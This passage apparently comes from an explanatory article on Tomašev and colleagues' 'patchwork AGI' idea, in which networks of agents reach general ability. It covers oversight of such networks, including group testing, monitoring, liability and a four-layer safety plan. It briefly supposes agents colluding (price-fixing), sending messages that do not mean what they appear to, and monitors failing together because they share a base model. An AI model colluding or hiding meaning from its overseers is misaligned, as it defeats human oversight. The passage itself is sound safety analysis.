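A stronger model can also remove the need for other agents. At the programming olympiad, a later general model did without much of what engineers had built around an earlier one. If single agents keep improving, jobs that now need several may need only one. Buyers may also prefer one system that they can leave to pursue an open-ended goal over a collection of services that they must assemble and supervise.

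On the other hand, a better model is also a better team member. A network can always give a job to its best agent alone, so apart from the overhead of choosing, a well-run network never has to do worse than that agent. The teams in Minecraft did poorly because their designers forced them to divide work that one agent should do. By this reasoning, a network would probably reach any given standard of general ability slightly before its best member did.

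The size of the network's lead over its best member matters in practice. If that member could do 99 per cent of what the network can do, the network would be a patchwork in name, but one model would dominate it. If it could do only half, much of the network's ability would come from how the agents work together. No experiment has measured this lead across a broad enough range of tasks, and it could change with each new model.

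### What a patchwork would mean for alignment

If the hypothesis is right, tests of single models will miss some dangerous abilities, so developers will have to test groups too. They cannot test every group, because a market with 100 agents contains 3,921,225 possible teams of four, and each team can be organised in different ways. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend watching the network as it runs for warning signs, such as sudden jumps in what groups can solve and clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information. They also want checks for collusion, such as price-fixing between agents that are supposed to be independent.

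Deciding who is responsible would also be harder. If the financial report gave the wrong profit, agent C might have misread a filing, D might have missed the anomaly, and A might have published the result without checking it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest following company law, which can hold a firm liable as a single body. They also suggest giving each agent an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner, and keeping records that nobody can alter. This works best when one firm owns the whole group, because a loose network with hundreds of owners has no obvious equivalent of the firm.

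Their wider plan has four layers of protection:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Set rules that limit harm from the group | Closed test environments, automatic halts, charges for actions that burden others |
| Baseline agent safety | Keep unreliable agents out | Resistance to manipulation, a dependable way to shut an agent down |
| Monitoring and oversight | Catch problems as they develop | Live tracking of risks, trained human overseers, deliberate attacks to find weaknesses |
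| Regulation | Enforce responsibility from outside | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international standards |

Tomašev and colleagues think a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can inspect the messages its members exchange, while reasoning inside a model is opaque. But this only helps if the messages mean what they appear to mean, and there may be far too many for people to read. The first layer also involves a trade-off: agents are useful because they can affect the outside world, but every channel that lets them do so can also let harm out. Safety checks cost money too, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones unless customers pay extra for certified safety.

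Several layers protect better than one only if they tend to fail at different times. If each of the four layers independently missed one dangerous event in ten, only one event in 10,000 would get past them all, but if they all missed the same events, one in ten would get through. Such shared failures are the most worrying risk in a network of copies. Tomašev and colleagues propose using AI judges to check whether agents have met their contracts, and AI systems to help people monitor the market. If the judges and monitors run on the same base model as the agents, a single flaw from training could affect all of them. Developers would then need to test that model as thoroughly as if it worked alone.
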